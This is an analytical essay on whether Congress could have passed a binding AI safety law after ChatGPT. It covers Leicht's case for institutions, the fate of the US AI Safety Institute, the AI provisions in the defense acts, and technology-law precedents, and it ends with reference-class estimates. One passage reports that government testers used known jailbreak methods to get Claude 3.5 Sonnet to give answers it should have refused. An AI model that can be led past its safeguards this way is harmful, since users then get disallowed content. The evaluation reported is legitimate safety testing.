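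On this view, Congress could have acted but chose not to, so a calmer House or a better-drafted bill would have made no difference. This fits some of what happened a year earlier, when staffers were already asking Orpheus how to regulate AI without losing to China. It also explains why senators agreed that AI was dangerous and still wrote a plan to speed up its development.

But Cowen's evidence is thin for a claim about a whole Congress. A guidance document shows what a few senators were willing to publish together, but it is weak evidence of how 100 senators and 435 representatives would have voted on a particular bill. Cowen also pointed to record stock prices and to the absence of papers predicting catastrophe in *Science* or *Nature*. Those facts are more relevant to whether AI is dangerous than to what Congress would pass. In *AI #65*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Cowen could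 hardly have chosen a worse moment to declare the movement dead. Cowen noted on Marginal Revolution that he had drafted the column before the latest controversies at OpenAI, and that his argument did not depend on them.

Rivalry with China could also help a bill. The 118th Congress made a bill on the origin of Covid one of its first two laws, approved a trade agreement with Taiwan, and included the measure against TikTok's Chinese ownership in the foreign-aid law of April 2024. Fear of China was a strong argument against licensing, which could have slowed American companies, but a weaker one against requiring those companies to report safety tests to the government. Advocates could also have used it to argue for rules to stop China from stealing American models.

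Cowen did not rule out a federal law. He complained about the hundreds of AI bills then pending in the states, and observed that such a rush has typically led Congress to step in with a single, less onerous set of rules. But he doubted that Washington wanted to hinder AI. His argument therefore counts heavily against a strict law and much less against a light one, particularly one that offered companies relief from state rules.

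### Why the number of laws misleads

Counting laws gives the renaming of a post office the same weight as a defense act, and it misses bills that pass inside other bills. Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, found hundreds of bills that passed this way, most often in the defense act for fiscal year 2024, the same act that dominated the page count for 2023. In the University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?*, Volden said that more than 200 bills became law on their own in 2024 and another 200 inside larger packages, which put the 118th Congress "nearly on par" with its predecessor. The practice continued in 2025, when The Fulcrum counted 196 enacted bills and news reports counted 61 laws.

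The 118th Congress compares less well when measured by pages of legislation. Its two sessions produced 4,350 pages of law, about half of the 8,742 that Roll Call gives for the 117th. Emergency spending during the pandemic inflated the earlier figure, so neither measure gives a clean comparison. The 118th Congress still legislated, though less than its predecessors.

Members even got AI measures through this way. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, got substantial portions of her AI ACCORD Act into a larger law, and Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, did the same with a bill on the provenance of digital content in defense. Neither measure imposed general duties on AI developers. The route also favored bills on the armed forces and national security. Senator John Cornyn of Texas got large portions of 12 bills into other laws, and nearly all of them were on those subjects.

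Peters's record counts against the view that strategy made no difference. He introduced 152 bills, and 15 became law as standalone bills. Thirteen of those had at least one Republican co-sponsor, and the other two named post offices in Michigan. Chairing a Senate committee helped him, but the average House committee chair got only about one bill enacted, the lowest rate Volden and Wiseman have found in records going back to 1973. Most of his bills were surely easier to support than an AI law. Still, the sponsors of an AI bill could have sought a Republican partner first, as he did, and advocates could have pressed them to do so.

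Congress also passed some large and difficult laws in these two years. The National Archives lists a 410-page aviation law, a 110-page foreign aid law and a 240-page water projects law. Defenders of the structural argument can fairly reply that leaders had little choice about most of these laws. Congress passes a defense authorization every year. It extended the expiring aviation programs four times before it agreed on the full law, and the surveillance powers would have lapsed without a renewal. No federal statute governing AI developers was about to expire, so leaders could let an AI bill wait without consequences for themselves.

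However, a substantial law could pass without a deadline. In July 2024 Biden signed a 36-page act whose title covers both grants for firefighters and measures "to advance the benefits of nuclear energy". Supporters of nuclear power had attached their bill to one that was already moving through Congress.

The disorder in the House even created a possible way to pass an AI bill. Wallach notes that Republicans broke ranks on procedural votes so often that their leaders had to rely on suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds vote. A bill with only Republican support could not pass this way, but an AI bill needed both parties anyway because of the Senate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could the US House Find a Path to a Bipartisan Budget Deal?* pointed out that relying on two-thirds votes for must-pass bills gave House Democrats more leverage over what went into them. Democrats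 could have used some of that leverage on AI, although they had many other demands.

### December 2023 and January 2025

The structural argument very nearly rules out a law signed by the end of 2023. Altman's hearing took place during the debt-limit crisis. After it, the House had only about ten working weeks without a fiscal deadline or a leadership fight, and it had no Speaker for most of October. A separate licensing or liability bill had no realistic chance in that time. The only plausible vehicle was that year's defense act. The rules would have allowed it to include a short reporting requirement, but somebody would have had to write the text by the summer and then win over the negotiators from both parties, when most offices were still asking what a large language model was.

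The argument is much weaker for the later deadline of January 2025. Biden signed 72 laws between January and October 2024, twice as many as in all of 2023, and then 168 more after the election. More than 50 of those 168 named post offices, but they also included the water law, a second defense act and an increase in Social Security benefits for some retired public employees. A political scientist writing in The Conversation (2024) had said that election years tend to raise output but expected little improvement from this Congress, and PolitiFact had warned that presidential election years are notorious for a lack of cooperation between the parties.

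This late rush was foreseeable. Pew Research Center's *Nothing lame about this lame duck* (2021) had already reported that lame-duck sessions were becoming more frequent and more productive, and the one in 2022 had produced 148 laws. Leaders had time for an AI provision in December 2024 if they wanted one. Showing that a law was impossible by then requires evidence that Johnson, the committee chairs or enough senators would have refused any binding text, which the calendar does not provide. Advocates who understood the calendar in June 2023 could have given up on passing a law in the first year and spent the next 18 months finding Republican sponsors for a few pages of the second defense act.

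## The case that only modest measures were within reach

A few pages in a defense act would have been much less than the licensing agency Altman described to the Senate. Some observers think advocates should have aimed for something that modest from the start. They accept that a licensing or liability law was out of reach, but think Congress could still have done something. In January 2024, Brookings published one version of this view, advising Congress to begin with incremental bills, such as one creating a bipartisan commission to recommend AI rules or one banning deceptive AI-generated depictions of candidates in political advertising. Neither bill would have regulated frontier model developers. Leicht argued this more fully that December, and he would have put the effort into institutions.

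### Leicht's argument

A month after Donald Trump's election victory, Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, judged the window too small for what advocates wanted from it, because he doubted that two years of advocacy had done much to raise the chance of a comprehensive safety law by, say, 2028. He pointed to the results so far. SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, had failed, and Biden's executive order was in danger. The European Union had passed its AI Act, but the law was very unpopular in the member states that mattered most to AI.

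He traced much of the trouble to timing. ChatGPT caught politicians' attention before AI could do most of the things safety advocates feared, such as assisting large cyberattacks or escaping its users' control. Strict rules would therefore have covered abilities that models did not yet have. Companies would have faced paperwork and reporting obligations immediately, and voters would have noticed no improvement in their lives.

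Advocates also had to describe these future dangers vividly enough to justify strict rules. Leicht says they usually hedged, but their caveats got lost in short meetings and press coverage, and people remembered the frightening scenarios. Some officials came to see AI-assisted biological weapons as a more urgent problem than the evidence justified. When later research suggested the current risk was limited, the advocates who had relied on that example lost credibility.

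A bill with obligations and penalties also gives its opponents a reason to organize, and they stay organized after it fails. Many critics of SB 1047 kept opposing it even after its sponsors made substantial concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective against the next bill, in California or Washington, because they already knew one another and knew which attacks worked. Some of the bill's allies were a liability too. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it, which made it easier for critics to portray supporters as people who simply wanted to slow AI down.

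Leicht thinks that founding a public institution avoids most of these drawbacks. A testing body imposes little on companies, so they have little reason to fight it. It can hire experts and build a reputation, so its recommendations will be influential at the next political opportunity. He would have used the first opportunity to build, fund and protect such bodies, and to write them into law.

His evidence about opponents comes mostly from California and Europe, and it bears more on whether pushing for strict rules was wise than on whether Congress could have passed them. Techdirt's *2024* (2024), written by a critic who considered the alarm a panic, also describes a backlash and uses SB 1047 and the AI Act as cautionary tales. Neither account explains away the fact that European legislators passed a binding law, which they had begun work on before ChatGPT existed.

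Leicht concedes that his verdict depends on there being another chance. If 2023 was the only one, he writes, advocates arguably "should have gone more all in". He also finds his advice less persuasive if AI advances in sudden jumps, without smaller accidents to warn people first. Events have favored him on the first point, since officials became alarmed again in 2026. That makes it possible to check whether an institution created during the first opportunity was of much use during the second.

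### A testing institute without a statute

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute two days after Biden signed his executive order. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute was to develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to test for emerging risks. Creating it did not require a bill, which a committee chair, the Speaker or 41 senators could have blocked.

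Britain's institute also began with the executive. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht attributes its founding to safety advocates' repeated meetings with Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. Persuading one head of government is much easier than finding 60 votes in the Senate, so the institutes' success is weak evidence that Congress would have passed even a modest law.

The American institute could test a model only if the developer cooperated. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). By the end of the year it had published two evaluations. In its evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, testers used publicly known methods to get around the model's safeguards and obtained answers it should have refused to give. The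 institute could publish that result but could not make Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the model. It tested OpenAI's o1 before the full model was released but published its report 13 days after the release.

Leicht's claim that institutions meet less resistance is only partly right. National Review's October 2024 opinion piece *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* accused the US AI Safety Institute of harboring apocalyptic thinking. It also described large technology companies' requests for Congress to give the institute a basis in law as "classic regulatory capture". Leicht plausibly blames such attacks on the institute's association with more contentious policies, but that association existed from the start, because the Commerce Department created the institute to support the executive order.

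### What the next administration did with it

*It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, from Jason Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy, warned that without a law, a departmental decision could change the institute's scope or eliminate it. It also noted that the institute's $10 million for fiscal 2024 was less than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore had announced for theirs.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February (Fortune, 2025), and by the end of the month staff were bracing for dismissals, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the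 center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate safety.

Observers could reasonably disagree about how much this changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, toward speed and global competition. But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the new mission covered "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, along with foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. The institute was already testing models for cyber and biological capabilities in 2024, so a good part of its work continued under the new name.

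The political interference of 2026 did more damage. In April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns's successor resigned after a few months. By November the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House had also asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three senior officials there outright. Some people thought this closeness to the president might bring the center more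 prominence and money, while critics feared he would mute its findings.

Leicht had predicted that established institutions would have a lot of influence in the next window. The center seems to have tested the technology only days before the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision. The center kept testing models and had some of the best technical talent in Washington, but neither the companies nor the rest of the government had any legal duty to listen to it.

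A lack of legal power cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain's institute has no direct regulatory powers either and appears to have had more influence. It also had far more money. ABC News puts the American center's $10 million a year at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer, which includes a federal loan in the American figure, puts Britain's funding at almost six times as much.

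Leicht did want these bodies to have more money and statutory protection, but Congress gave the center only modest funding and no statute. A law could have guaranteed the center's existence and listed its duties, though a president would probably still have chosen who ran it. The center still had no statute in June 2026, when a House committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

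### The AI provisions Congress did pass

Congress passed some AI measures in 2023 as part of the defense authorization act, which Biden signed on 22 December. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2023) lists 13 of them. The most substantial are in a subtitle on AI, which AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023) reproduces in full. The table gives the main provisions from both sources.

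| Section of the act | What it requires | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1542 | Develop a "bug bounty" program, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, for AI models the military is adopting | The Defense Department's chief AI officer |
| 1543 | Hold a prize competition for technology that detects or watermarks AI-generated content | The secretary of defense |
| 1544 | Write AI strategies and guidance, including on human oversight where AI helps plan lethal operations, and check the department's AI against a responsible-use framework | The secretary of defense |
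| 1545 | Study the vulnerabilities of military AI | The secretary of defense |
| 6303 | Designate a chief AI officer | The State Department |
| 7513 | Set policies for acquiring and using AI | The director of national intelligence |

None of the 13 imposed a general duty on private developers. The closest were the rules for companies that sell to the military. Section 1542 required defense contracts to allow for participation in the bug bounty program where appropriate, but it explicitly let the Pentagon adopt a model without running the program first. Section 1544 required the department to stop using any AI that failed its framework and could not be fixed, so a supplier might lose business. The subtitle placed no requirements on companies that sold nothing to the Pentagon.

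The act does show that a must-pass bill could get AI provisions through even a bitterly divided Congress quickly. The Senate passed its version by 86 votes to 11 and the House passed its own almost on party lines, yet at least seven of the 13 provisions had been in both versions. The Senate had adopted a package of four AI amendments by the end of July, little more than two months after Altman's hearing, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI ‘Group of Four’ amendments package in Senate NDAA*. Two of the package's measures, the bug bounty and the vulnerability study, became law. The package also called for a report on AI regulation, but Akin Gump's list of key provisions in the final bill does not include it.

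The signing went largely unnoticed. A month later, Brookings wrote that Congress had yet to pass any legislation on AI. In *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions*, Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2024) described the AI provisions in the following year's defense act as the first of the 118th Congress. They judged that these provisions did not substantially regulate AI either, and mostly assigned defense agencies work such as pilot programs.

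Low visibility probably helped these measures, since instructions to the Pentagon gave AI companies little to oppose. A rule requiring every frontier developer to report its safety tests would have drawn the attention of their lobbyists and of other committees. The defense acts therefore show that Congress could pass AI provisions in defense bills, but not whether it could have imposed a duty on private companies the same way.

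### Whether small steps delay larger ones

Modest measures might also satisfy the demand for action without doing enough. A member of Congress who can point to a government testing institute has an answer for worried voters, and less reason to spend time on a difficult bill. Leicht himself raises a related danger in *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy*, which lists the "normalization of inaction" among four threats to the future of AI evaluations as a policy. If testers report a dangerous ability and no one responds, officials may get used to not acting on such reports.

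There is little direct evidence that this happened in Congress, and later events partly suggest the opposite. In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would have required frontier companies to hire an independent auditor licensed by the center. The voluntary institute had given the drafters an existing body on which to build this binding duty. By the summer, however, the bill had almost no chance of passing because of a dispute over how far it should override state laws, Transformer reported.

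### Where the middle view draws its line

Leicht counts reporting obligations among the burdens that make early regulation unpopular. The testing institute is therefore the furthest measure he treats as within reach, just short of reporting obligations, the mildest binding measure. He largely agrees with those who think Congress would not have passed a binding statute, but he thinks advocates still had something worth winning.

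A stronger version of the middle view holds that Congress could have passed a short reporting requirement with a penalty attached. That would answer the question with a cautious yes, and it is the version that matters most here. But Congress did not pass even the weaker bill to give the institute legal authority, which would have left developers free to decline testing. That bill had sponsors from both parties and support from large AI companies. In late 2024 Obernolte was "highly confident" that at least part of it would be attached to another bill, as NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported. A reporting requirement would have faced at least as many obstacles, with less help from the industry.

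## What Congress's record on technology laws predicts

By the spring of 2024, Congress had held dozens of hearings on privacy, competition, child safety and AI. But the forced sale of TikTok was the only significant technology regulation it had passed in six years, according to the Center for American Progress's *Congress Must Take More Steps on Technology Regulation*. People who think no AI law was possible in 2023 rely heavily on this record. The record is relevant because an AI bill would have gone through the same committees and faced many of the same companies. However, Congress has passed some technology laws, a few of them very quickly. How much the failures predict depends on who stopped those bills and which of the older bills an AI safety law resembles.

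### Privacy

Congress came closest to a general privacy law in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed to provide a product or service, and given people a restricted right to sue. The senior Democrat and senior Republican on each chamber's commerce committee negotiated over the bill, and all but Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee, agreed on a text. The bill still moved fast in the House. It was introduced on 21 June 2022 and had its first subcommittee vote two days later (Kerry, 2024, *Is there hope for privacy legislation in this Congress?*). In July the full committee approved it 53 to 2.

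The bill went no further because Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker, would not schedule a vote. California's governor and its privacy agency objected to the bill's preemption of state law, although the bill preserved parts of state law and let the California agency enforce the new federal rules. A coalition of 48 groups asked Pelosi to hold a vote anyway. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, adds that some influential California representatives were ready to defy her if she held one. The bill probably had a majority in the House, but Cantwell might still have blocked it in the Senate.

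Two years later, Cantwell and the House committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, proposed a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). It cleared a subcommittee on 23 May 2024 but failed before the full committee could vote on it in June. McMorris Rodgers had dropped a civil rights provision to satisfy some Republicans, which lost her the support of Democrats and many advocacy groups. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, opposed letting individuals sue. According to Kerry, Speaker Johnson and his deputy, Steve Scalise, reportedly warned McMorris Rodgers not to hold the markup.

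House Republicans then tried writing a bill alone. Their SECURE Data Act, released in April 2026, has no private right to sue and would broadly override state privacy laws. The two sides were still far apart at a June hearing. The dispute over preemption gets harder to settle each year because every new state law gives more officials something to defend. Kerry counted 14 states with such laws in March 2024, and Prokerala's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reported 22 by June 2026.

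Supporters of regulation can also help defeat a bill. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that has asked Congress for a privacy law for more than 25 years, calls a weak law "worse than passing no law at all" in *Proposed U.S. Privacy Legislation*.

### Child safety

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) had even more support than the privacy bills, and it has not become law either. Senator Blumenthal and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced it in February 2022. It would give online platforms a legal "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable steps against harms to children such as eating disorders and depression. By February 2024 it had more than 60 co-sponsors, enough for cloture. That July the Senate combined it with COPPA 2.0, an update of the 1998 children's privacy law, and passed the package by 91 votes to 3.

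Johnson never brought the package to the House floor. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a major obstacle was the belief that parts of KOSA infringed the First Amendment, because platforms afraid of penalties might suppress lawful speech. Blumenthal replied that the bill regulated product design, as safety rules for toasters and cars do.

Both chambers have acted since but have not agreed. In March 2026 a House committee approved the KIDS Act package by 28 votes to 24 along party lines. The Washington Times (2026) called this at least the Republicans' third attempt in two years to make KOSA acceptable to their own members. The House version replaces a duty of care for platforms with "reasonable policies". The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, won over its senior Democrat by agreeing that states could keep stricter laws, and on 29 June the House passed the package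 by 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). That was 11 votes more than the two-thirds it needed under suspension of the rules.

MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported that Blumenthal had called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate" a week earlier. In August the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA unanimously, according to *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026). When Blumenthal asked for unanimous consent to pass it shortly before the midterm recess, Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that members in each chamber considered the duty of care non-negotiable.

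KOSA was still unsettled in June 2026, when the White House was offering to support it if Congress would block state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*. COPPA 2.0, which Senator Edward Markey has promoted in some form since 2011, passed the Senate as a separate bill without objection in March 2026 and was then left pending in the House.

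As the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) showed, a bill can have a popular cause, grieving parents at its hearings and the support of 91 senators, and still fail because the Speaker of the House does not consent to it. KOSA's sponsor, Senator Richard Blumenthal, was also one of the two senators behind the strict AI licensing framework of 2023. An AI bill would therefore have had an experienced sponsor, but his experience was not enough to get KOSA passed.

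### Section 230 and platform antitrust

Section 230 is a 1996 provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Both Trump and Biden have called for its repeal. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the defense authorization act, partly because it left Section 230 in place, and Congress overrode him. The parties agreed that the law was bad but wanted opposite things from a new one, because many Republicans thought platforms removed too much speech and many Democrats thought they removed too little.

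Narrower changes have done somewhat better. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which removed the protection for sites that facilitate sex trafficking. The EARN IT Act, which would have removed the protection for child sexual abuse material, won unanimous approval from the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2020, 2022 and 2023 but never reached the Senate floor. A related bill from Hawley and Durbin, the STOP CSAM Act, would let victims sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitate abuse. In November 2026 it was part of a proposed amendment to the Senate's defense bill, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026).

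The main antitrust bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of rivals that depend on them. Klobuchar and the Republican Chuck Grassley introduced it in the Senate in October 2021, and the Judiciary Committee approved it 16 to 6 in January 2022. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta fought it hard, and some Democrats worried that it would hinder content moderation. Schumer never scheduled a vote. In December 2022, however, Congress used a spending law to raise the fees companies pay when they propose large mergers and to help state attorneys general keep antitrust cases in the courts of their choice.

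The 2022 privacy bill, KOSA and the antitrust bill all left committee with support from both parties, but Pelosi, Johnson and Schumer, respectively, declined to schedule votes on them. Only one of the three leaders was a Republican, so hostility between the parties does not explain most of Congress's failure to pass technology laws. Even a lopsided committee vote for an AI bill would have been little evidence that it would pass.

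### The technology laws that passed

| Law | From first introduction to signature | Vehicle | Main opponents | What helped it pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (1998) | About 3 months | Year-end spending law | Few, once the sponsors dropped its rules for teenagers | A federal study of children's websites and a sympathetic group to protect |
| FOSTA (2018) | 12 months | Its own bill | Civil liberties groups and, at first, technology companies | A Senate investigation of one notorious website; the industry's main lobby gave way |
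| CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | 26 months | A House spending bill whose text the Senate replaced | Critics of corporate subsidies; House Republican leaders | A chip shortage, rivalry with China and billions for industry |
| TikTok divestiture law (2024) | 50 days | Foreign aid package | TikTok; free-speech groups | A Chinese owner and a package that leaders had to pass |
| Take It Down Act (2025) | 11 months | Its own bill | Digital rights groups | Named victims, company support and the First Lady |

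The children's privacy law, which required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13, is the best precedent for regulating a young industry. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, told Congress that 89 percent of the children's websites it had surveyed collected personal information and that very few let parents control it. Senators introduced a bill in July, and President Bill Clinton signed it in October as part of a large spending law. Lawmakers from both parties, the FTC and much of the industry wanted roughly the same short list of requirements.

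The CHIPS Act shows that Congress can pass a big technology law, but it consisted mostly of subsidies. Companies had to accept limits on expanding in China only if they took the money, so the act provides little evidence about whether Congress would impose duties on unwilling companies.

TikTok certainly opposed the law that required its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell it or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. TikTok's chief executive led a large lobbying effort against the bill, but a coalition from both parties defeated it (Dennis and Barinka, 2024, *Congress puts TikTok divest-or-ban bill on fast track*). The bill's sponsors drafted it in secret and introduced it on 5 March 2024. A House committee approved it by 50 votes to 0 two days later, and the full House passed it by 352 to 65 on 13 March.

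The bill slowed in the Senate, where Cantwell and others were considering changes. Johnson got it passed by adding it to his aid package for Ukraine and other countries, to attract Republican votes for the aid, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *'Thunder run'* (2024). The only change the House made for the Senate was to give ByteDance nine months to sell instead of six. Schumer later explained that "we had to get the supplemental bill passed as quickly as possible" (quoted in The Week, 2024). The same package included a smaller measure that stops data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries.

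Observers predicted the TikTok law badly, which is a reason not to assume that technology laws are impossible. Kerry, who follows Congress closely, saw negligible progress on TikTok in the two years before the bill appeared. But The Dispatch warns that the quick votes made passage look easier than it was. Trump had tried to ban the app by executive order in 2020, and members had been receiving warnings about it for years. The fifty days cover only the public part of the campaign. Passage also didn't settle the matter, because Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement in 2025.

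The Take It Down Act did impose a duty on American companies. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the FTC can enforce this duty by treating a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice. The law is not a binding statute in the sense used here, because it governs people who post images and sites that host them rather than developers of AI models, but it is the closest Congress has come to passing one since ChatGPT's release.

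Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the first version of the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and the Senate passed it that December. It was also included in a draft year-end spending bill, but House Republicans abandoned that draft after Trump and Elon Musk attacked it, so the sponsors had to reintroduce the act in January 2025. The Senate passed it without objection in February, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

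The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk* lists Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and Amazon among more than 120 supporting organizations. Supporting the bill was easy for these companies because few of them wanted to host nonconsensual intimate images and complying would cost them little by their standards. Victims had told their stories to members of Congress in person, including Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a boy at her school made fake images of her. PBS's *Trump signs Take It Down Act* reported that Melania Trump lobbied for the bill at the Capitol in her first public appearance after returning as First Lady.

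Even this formula does not always work. A companion measure, the DEFIANCE Act, would let people sue over AI-generated intimate images of themselves. It passed the Senate in January 2026, but Mollenkamp found that the House still had not taken it up ten months later.

### Three older cases

Most of these technology bills addressed harms that had already happened. Frontier AI's worst dangers lay in the future, so Congress's response to new dangers and sudden shocks in other fields is also relevant.

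The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the most ambitious precedent. It gave a civilian commission control of nuclear research and made the government the sole owner of the material needed for bombs. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima and about seven months after Senator Brien McMahon introduced it. Physicists from the wartime bomb project had campaigned in Washington against an earlier bill that would have given the military more power, and they largely won.

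The physicists' influence on postwar atomic energy law offers advocates of AI regulation some encouragement, but the physicists had an easier task. The government already owned the laboratories, there was no private nuclear industry to oppose a law, and the wartime project needed a permanent legal basis. Some law was almost certain to pass, and the scientists changed which one did.

The fight over recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 resembles AI in 2023 much more closely. Biologists had learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some warned that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. In 1974 scientists called for a pause on some experiments, and the next year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in 1976, but these bound only the researchers it funded. Members of Congress introduced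 more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to everyone, and Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to oversee the work.

None of the bills reached a floor vote. Hundreds of scientists lobbied against them, newer experiments suggested the danger was smaller than feared, and Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in September 1977. Members also disagreed about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones, such as those in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Private companies generally said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily, which made a law look less urgent.

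The debates over gene splicing and AI have uncomfortable parallels. Both involved experts who raised the alarm and then divided, voluntary promises, a quarrel over preemption, and no accident. One difference favors an AI law. The evidence on gene splicing became reassuring within about two years, whereas AI models have become more dangerous since 2023. But Congress did not have that later evidence when it was deciding how to respond to ChatGPT.

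The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 shows how a disaster can change a bill's chances of passing. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. The House passed a fairly mild bill on corporate accounting in April 2002, while the accounting industry fought a stricter one in the Senate. On 25 June, the telephone company WorldCom admitted to misstating its accounts by $3.8 billion. The Senate passed the stricter bill 97 to 0 on 15 July, and President George W. Bush signed the final law on 30 July. Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate, as in 2023.

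This is the best precedent for Green-Lowe's strategy of having a text ready for a crisis. Senator Paul Sarbanes's committee had approved the stricter bill a week before the WorldCom news, so the Senate had a bill to vote on while members were afraid of their voters. Without the WorldCom scandal, Congress might well have passed the milder bill or nothing.

Not every shock produces a law, and people who argue from history tend to remember the ones that did. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Mark Zuckerberg testified before Congress the next month, but no federal privacy law followed. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave Congress the company's internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers, which helped inspire a bill called the Kids Online Safety Act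 (KOSA).

### Choosing a reference class

The estimate depends heavily on the reference class, which is the set of past cases used to judge the chances of a new one. The table counts campaigns for a law, so several versions of the same bill count once unless stated otherwise. A plain success rate would give a probability of zero to anything that has never happened, which a tiny sample can't justify. The last column therefore uses a standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success next time as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* attempts.

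| Reference class | Cases counted | Became law | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive rules for domestic technology firms | General privacy, KOSA, broad Section 230 reform, platform antitrust | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| The same four, counted once per Congress from 2021 to January 2025 | Two Congresses each | 0 of 8 | 10% |
| All technology measures | The same four; the five laws in the previous table and the data broker law; COPPA 2.0, STOP CSAM and DEFIANCE | 6 of 13 | 47% |
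| Technology measures aimed mainly at domestic firms | As above, without CHIPS, TikTok and DEFIANCE | 4 of 10 | 42% |
| Laws after a shock, famous examples only | Atomic energy, Sarbanes–Oxley | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| Laws after a shock, with two forgotten ones | As above, plus Cambridge Analytica and the Haugen disclosures | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| New danger, no disaster yet | Recombinant DNA | 0 of 1 | 33% |

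The estimate ranges from 10 to 75 percent, so people can choose the row that supports the conclusion they prefer. The samples are very small, and the 33 percent in the last row comes almost entirely from the correction. The rows for all technology measures also overstate the success rate, because laws are easy to find years later while most failed bills leave little trace. The true rate for serious attempts at a technology law must therefore be well below 47 percent. The unfinished bills could still pass, which would raise the rate.

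The second row is the best guide for a licensing or liability law. It covers a single Congress, as the question about 2023 does, and a licensing law would have put broad and costly duties on some of the richest companies in the country. If anything, 10 percent is too high, because the privacy bill had years of hearings and drafts behind it by 2022, while AI licensing had a policy paper and a few weeks of attention. The estimate is also more uncertain in both directions than eight independent attempts would make it, since the same leaders and companies stopped several of them.

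A short duty to report safety tests would have resembled the four laws that put duties on domestic firms, which were all narrow. It needed no private right to sue, and Congress could have put it in the defense act as a national security measure. The TikTok and data broker bills got into the foreign aid package in much the same way. Congressional aides cited in Axios' *How data privacy made it into the foreign aid package* (2024) said the two bills fitted there because the package dealt with national security, although neither bill concerned military aid.

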